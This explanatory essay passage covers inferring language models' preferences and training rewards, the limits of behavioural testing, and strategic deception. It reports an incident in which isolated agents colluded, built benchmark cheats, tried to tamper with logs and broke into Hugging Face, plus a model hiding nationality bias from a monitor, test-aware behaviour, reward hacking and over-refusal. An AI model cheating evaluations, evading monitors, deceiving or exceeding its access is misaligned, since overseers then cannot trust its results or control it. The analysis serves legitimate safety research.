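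It is also possible that the ranking affects decisions about outcomes but not the quality of other work. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. If so, a ranking of nationalities may be harmless in a model that writes incident reports but harmful in one that allocates aid. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This seems right about effort, but if they also mean choices such as who receives aid, the conclusion goes further than their experiment. They also could not afford to test the most capable models.

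### How consistent are the choices?

The Boltzmann formula exactly describes one kind of choice that a language model makes, the choice of the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one using the formula, with the scores in place of action values. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is McFadden's model of choice, except that an economist has to estimate the scores from people's choices, while anyone with access to a language model's internal calculations can read them directly.

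However, the scores belong to tokens, not to the options they stand for. If a model answers "A" to choose a certain investment, nothing in the formula ensures that "B" will get the same score when that investment is listed second. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether twelve models met the standard requirements for a stable preference when choosing between investments described by their risk and average return.

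The models did well on the requirements that concern the investments themselves. They rejected options that were worse in every respect, responded smoothly to gradual changes and ranked the options without cycles. They did worse when only the presentation changed. Moving an investment within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. The Boltzmann formula rules out the second effect for a fixed set of scores, but adding an option changes the prompt, so the model calculates new scores.

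The ranking of a model's preferences was therefore more stable than their strength. That is a problem for an observer who infers how much better one option is from how often the model chooses it, as with the robot's mistakes in the park. Averaging over both orders of presentation, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes a simple bias towards the first option, but a model that always answers "A" will look indifferent between all outcomes.

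All twelve models were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between the companies that made them. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a risk attitude they specified, and its choices closely matched the target. An observer could use such a model to check whether an inference method recovers a known preference.

The choices above are a model's own. Developers also ask models to judge what a particular person would prefer, and inconsistency in those judgments has a different meaning. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of somebody's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

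Suppose a model answers that a person would pay at most $200 for room X and $260 for room Y, and the listed prices are $150 and $180. The person would gain $50 from X and $80 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between the rooms. If the model answers $10 when asked for that figure directly, no pair of values for the two rooms fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this sort, mostly between the two types of question, and averaging over repeated answers doesn't remove them. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgments. This matters to anyone who uses a model to act for a customer, but it isn't evidence about the model's own preferences. The model may have no stake in which room the person chooses, and its answers can be consistent and still wrong about the person.

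*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* compares these points of view within one task. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake and given it between one and five stars. The language model chooses what the speaker would tell the friend from options such as "not amazing". Other versions put the language model in the speaker's place or treat it as an assistant. The researchers fitted a softmax model, which has the same form as the Boltzmann model, with separate weights for being informative, being kind and appearing to care about one or the other. Instructions to be kind or informative changed the language models' weights more than they change people's. The inferred weights therefore describe a language model under a particular prompt and may not carry over to another prompt.

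### Recovering the reward used in training

The same paper followed open models through further training and found that their weights shifted most in the first quarter of that training. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) for this. They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers who run the training themselves know the reward, so they can check whether IRL recovers it.

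Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They assumed that the reward for a text was a weighted sum of features from the original model's internal activity. They then looked for weights that gave non-toxic texts from the trained model clearly higher rewards than toxic texts from the original model. The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic texts with 84.2 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85 per cent.

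Both figures are slightly better than the true reward's own accuracy. This calls for caution, because an exact copy of the reward would make the same mistakes as the original. The choice of texts also made the inference much easier. Every preferred text was non-toxic and every rejected one was toxic, so the researchers had already supplied the distinction that an observer would need to discover. In a simpler test with single adjectives, the inferred reward identified 90 per cent of the texts in the target class, but its ranking correlated with the true one at only 0.40. Joselowitz and colleagues stress that different rewards can explain the same output.

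A newer method doesn't require labels on the texts it compares. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from the assumption that RLHF changes the probability of an answer y according to

P_after(y) = P_before(y) × exp(R(y)/T) / Z,

where R is the reward, Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one, and T sets how strongly training discouraged the model from departing from its earlier behaviour. This is the Boltzmann model with the original language model's habits as the starting point, in place of equal probabilities. If training triples the probability of one answer and halves that of another, their rewards differ by T × log 6, or about 1.8T.

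Beigi and colleagues avoided calculating these probabilities by training a network to pick out the one answer in five that came from the trained model. They proved that the scores this network learns play the role of R in the formula. When they tried this with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards ranked 84 to 88 per cent of pairs of answers the same way. They also trained a fresh copy of the original language model on the inferred reward. Its answers beat those of the first trained model in 46 to 49 per cent of direct comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean that the two models were equally good.

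Beigi and colleagues aimed to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers, for instance by padding them. They split the inferred reward into features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known hacked answers. In one set of tests, they found 22 features linked to long-winded writing, such as restating a point or adding needless caveats. A score built from such features was higher for a hacked answer than for a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the type of hacking. Training against similar features in an overcautious model cut the share of harmless requests it refused from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent.

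The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers, so it is of limited use for kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed. It also compares a model only with the version before RLHF. If the original model already flattered its users and RLHF left this unchanged, the ratio of probabilities is 1 and the inferred reward does not reflect the flattery. Because Z differs between prompts, the observer can compare the rewards of two answers only if they respond to the same prompt.

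Even if researchers recovered the training reward exactly, they could not tell from it what the model will pursue. The reward would explain how training changed the model's answers to the sampled prompts, but the model may act differently in situations unlike those.

### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

One such difference is whether the model is in a test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that tests can't identify a model's objective if its behaviour may depend on signs of being tested. The theorem has three assumptions:

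- the observer sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations;
- the possible objectives include some that make behaviour depend on cues associated with testing; and
- at least two objectives produce the same behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

With these assumptions, each possible test result has the same probability under both objectives, so no analysis of the results can distinguish them. The tests can only narrow the candidates to a class of objectives that match in this way, and repeating the same tests doesn't shrink that class.

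The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem would not apply to an observer who could rule out such pairs in advance, say by reading the model's code. It is still useful because it states what an observer can infer from a perfect test record. Earlier results on what IRL can identify assumed that the robot behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and this theorem describes what an observer can no longer identify without that assumption.

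An agent may behave differently in tests and in real use without planning to deceive. Santos-Grueiro describes a grid in which a bridge crosses deadly lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails during tests, but in real use they are missing half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. A second has learned to steer by the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. A third wants to minimise its steps, and takes a dangerous short cut whenever missing guardrails suggest that it isn't being tested. All three cross safely in every test, so we can't tell from the results whether an agent is sound, fragile or strategic.

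Hiding the signs of a test limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that if the two are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in natural units, that the available cues carry about whether the model is in a test. If a yes-or-no cue lets a model guess correctly only 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005, and no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in real use than in a test. This gives little protection against rare misbehaviour. The software agent that waited for a rare sign of real use gets almost no information on average, but it can still act on the sign when it appears.

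Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave in this way. The model complied perfectly when the prompt was explicit that a test was under way, but less reliably when the prompt only implied it. The demonstration used harmless content and ordinary training methods. It shows that a language model can behave this way, but not that the behaviour arises without anyone intending it.

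Santos-Grueiro cites earlier studies in which models adapted to an assessment, for instance by underperforming. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, report that current models show early signs of being able to scheme, and that modern training methods have not eliminated scheming. These findings suggest that models can respond to signs of a test, but they don't show how often a model recognises a realistic, unannounced test.

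### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators had to infer why. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws, and the agents clearly knew they were in a test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

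In a joint investigation, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. They judged that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers (quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

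Either motive could have led to the attack, so the break-in itself does little to distinguish them. The agents' earlier progress is more informative. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. An agent that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to continue, but the agents spent several days on ways to make the scorer accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

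The inference resembles the one from the gap in the wall, where a dot that ignores a short cut to B is probably not heading for B. In both cases, the observer asks what an agent with each aim would have done next. The inference assumes the agents are reasonably competent, since a confused agent might keep looking for answers it didn't need. But the investigators didn't have to rely on actions alone, because OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

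If the agents had wanted the answers, storing them more securely might have prevented the attack. It would have done little to stop agents that could already produce the answers and wanted to know whether the scorer would accept them. But getting the answers and checking the scorer are both means to passing the test, and the evidence for one aim over the other doesn't show why the agents wanted to pass. They might have valued a high score for its own sake, or they might have been trying too hard to complete the task they had been given.

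OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype, and OpenAI had deactivated it, so nobody outside the company could rerun it under altered conditions. The most direct test of motive would have been to give the agents a full description of the scorer, or remove the answers from Hugging Face, and see whether they still attacked. The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts, and at least one of these analyses failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR has since urged AI companies to routinely investigate the motives behind serious incidents and find out how training produced those motives.

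### When is deception strategic?

Tampering with logs looks like deception, but it is harder to say what kind. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind call deception strategic if a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector for strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples don't yet exist, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

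Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened without planning to change what a predator believes, whereas a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. Smith and colleagues think a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. They are less sure about a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but penalised it if a monitor saw nationality mentioned in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It could have been planning to fool the monitor, or it could have picked up a habit of writing harshly about those applicants.

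To tell a habit from a plan, an experimenter can change what the target believes. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. This test resembles the definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. By this standard, the Hugging Face agents were doing more than repeating a habit, because they revised their methods for days as they learned about the scorer. But the scorer was a program, and the investigators found that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to avoid human notice, so it is debatable whether their behaviour belongs among the examples for a detector meant to protect people.

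Role-play causes a second difficulty. Models normally act as honest assistants, so researchers often put them in a fictional situation that encourages lying. A model that lies there may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be following what it takes to be an instruction to play a part.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. If the model then contradicts an answer it gave in another conversation, it may be honestly reporting its new belief, in which case it is no more deceptive than the corridor robot with the false map.

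Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, such as looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, or collecting cases from real use. They expect most of these approaches to run into similar difficulties. For current models, they accept labels based on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but they doubt this will be a complete solution for future models. Without the written reasoning, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have had to infer the agents' motive from the agents' messages and actions, some of which the agents had designed to mislead the scorer.
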